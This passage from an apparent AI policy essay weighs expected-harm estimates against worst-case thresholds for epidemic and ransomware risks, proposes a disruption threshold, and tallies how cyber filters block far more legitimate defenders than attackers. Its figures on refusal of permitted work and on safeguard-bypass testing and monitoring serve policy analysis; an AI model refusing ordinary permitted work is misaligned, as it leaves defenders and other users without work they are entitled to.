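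Suppose, with invented probabilities, that model A raises the annual chance of an epidemic by one in 100,000, and that the epidemic would kill a million people. Using the earlier value of $8.75 million per life, the added harm is:

(1 ÷ 100,000) × 1,000,000 × $8.75 million = $87.5 million a year

Model B cannot help with an epidemic, but leads to one extra attack as costly as the one on JLR every five years:

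0.2 × $2.5 billion = $500 million a year

A worst-case threshold would apply only to model A. But model B's expected harm is almost six times as high, so a developer with money for only one safeguard should probably spend it on model B.

This method's weakness is that the ranking depends on a number nobody can check. If the chance of an epidemic were ten times higher, model A would add $875 million a year and become the more dangerous of the two. A company under pressure to release model A could choose a low estimate.

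A developer can reduce this problem by relying on expected harm mainly where records are good, as they are for ransomware. For epidemics, it would be safer to calculate a range and require safeguards if the top of the range is unacceptable. This is less consistent than using a single number for everything, but it fits the evidence better.

A single total also does not show who suffers. A carmaker's lost profits and a patient's delayed treatment could come to the same sum, but most people would not consider them equally bad. Developers should therefore publish their estimates of deaths, interrupted services and financial losses separately, even if they also combine them.

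### Adding a threshold for disruption

The remaining option is to keep the worst-case threshold and add another for disruptive attacks. This assumes that many capable attackers want to interrupt services, make money or avoid blame, and have little use for help with killing people. The evidence for this from past ransomware and sabotage is much stronger than the evidence from past biological attacks for any estimate of how many people want to cause an epidemic.

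Regulators in other fields already measure disruption without counting deaths. The US Department of Energy requires electricity companies to report any loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour or longer. An AI threshold could use similar units, such as the number of people without an essential service multiplied by the hours it was unavailable. It would also need a figure for financial loss that included lost business. Otherwise it would omit the JLR attack, because cars are not an essential service. And it should add up similar incidents over a year, to include fraud and small ransomware attacks.

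No single number of deaths could suit every kind of attack. Fifty deaths would be close to the worst outcome of most bombings, but in an outbreak of a contagious disease, many more might follow. In a ransomware attack, 50 deaths would be extraordinary, and investigators might struggle to prove that the attack caused even one of them. Lowering California's figure from 50 people to five would include attacks like the anthrax letters, but still not the ones on JLR or Change Healthcare. Raising it to 1,000 would exclude attacks like the one in Tokyo and make little difference to planning for epidemics.

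The main objection to a lower threshold for disruption is that almost every good model might cross it. OpenAI has treated some of its models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, because the ability to find software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. If crossing the lower threshold meant withholding the model, society would lose much useful work to prevent attacks that victims can often recover from.

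This would be a serious problem if every threshold had the same consequences, but the consequences can differ. A model that crossed the disruption threshold could require monitoring, incident reports and identity checks for the riskiest features. Its developer would withhold it only if it also crossed the worst-case threshold and lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI's legal framework already has three tiers for cyberattacks, so adding consequences of different severity would be a fairly small change.

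More thresholds would also mean more paperwork, which could be hard on small companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* offers one way to limit this burden, which is to apply new rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. But a smaller company's model could still be good enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a service.

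### What wider restrictions cost

Restrictions on cyber requests fall heavily on defenders, because testing a system's security involves looking for ways to break into it. Before releasing its model Astra, OpenAI warned that its safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and some tasks with no obvious connection to security. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

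The delay had a purpose. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. But while defenders wait for access, some flaws stay unfixed, and attackers may find them with another company's model.

Even a very accurate filter can block many more honest users than attackers. Suppose a company receives 10 million cyber requests, of which one in 10,000 is malicious. Its filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others:

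1,000 × 0.90 = 900 malicious requests blocked

9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990 legitimate requests blocked

The filter blocks about 111 legitimate requests for every malicious one. If each mistake wastes ten minutes, users lose more than 16,000 hours. These numbers are invented, but most AI models have so few attackers among their users that the same problem is likely to arise.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm. A ratio of 111 to one might be acceptable for requests about making a disease more contagious, where a single success could kill thousands of people. It would be much harder to defend for requests to translate a message or summarize public information about a port, even though saboteurs might make them too. Blocking those 900 requests would also not prevent 900 attacks, because some users will rephrase the request or turn to a model with no safeguards.

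Biology has a similar conflict. Anthropic acknowledges that the abilities that speed up drug discovery can also make dangerous viruses cheaper to develop. The conflict is spreading to mathematics. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extends the company's restrictions to new ways of breaking widely used encryption, which honest researchers also look for when they test a system's security.

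These burdens can be reduced. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled unsafe requests better than the previous model while also refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to users it has flagged as high risk, which spares most people the inconvenience. In November it went further by offering trusted defenders *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding and fixing software flaws. But vetting takes time, and it favours large security firms over volunteers who maintain free software and may have no employer to vouch for them. OpenAI also says that checking Astra's work for unauthorized actions takes significant computing power.

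### Which harms need something other than limits on models?

OpenAI's own rules offer one possible way to decide. The company closely tracks a capability only if, among other conditions, the harm would be impossible with older tools and would either be immediate or have no feasible remedy. An epidemic started with AI's help could meet both conditions. Most ransomware meets neither, because criminals used it before AI and victims can usually restore their systems. Recovery may still come too late for some people, as with the patient who died after the attack in London.

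Influence campaigns are a good candidate for monitoring. A single political post looks much the same whether a voter or a foreign government wrote it, so refusing individual requests would mostly obstruct ordinary users. A company can learn more by looking for hundreds of accounts that behave alike. OpenAI likewise argues in its legal framework that monitoring after release is a better response to such campaigns than testing beforehand. When campaigns use open-weight models, social media platforms have to look for the fake accounts instead.

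Police are better placed than AI developers to deal with saboteurs whom a foreign state recruits online. AI may help with the recruiting messages, but someone still has to collect a parcel or set a fire, and a model's refusal to translate the messages would be only a minor obstacle. Police have less power over the officials who ordered the attack, or over ransomware gangs in countries that will not arrest them. The BlackCat gang became more dangerous to hospitals after the FBI disrupted it.

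For most disruptive cyberattacks, resilience probably offers the most protection, because it works whatever the attacker wants and whichever model they use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* attributes much of the problem to insecure software, weak access controls, and underfunded maintenance and recovery. The NotPetya attack showed how much a simple backup can matter. It destroyed nearly every copy of the data that controlled access to the shipping company Maersk's network. According to *Wired*, Maersk rebuilt the network from one copy in Ghana that survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

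An AI company has a reason to emphasize other people's security, since limits on its models drive customers away. The advice is still sound, but somebody has to pay for the security. The Cyber Monitoring Centre expected JLR to bear more than half of the £1.9 billion loss, leaving several hundred million pounds to fall on suppliers, dealers and others who had no say in the company's security. The British government also guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the supply chain. A company that can pass on so much of the damage is likely to spend too little on preventing it, so governments may have to require better security from businesses that thousands of others depend on.
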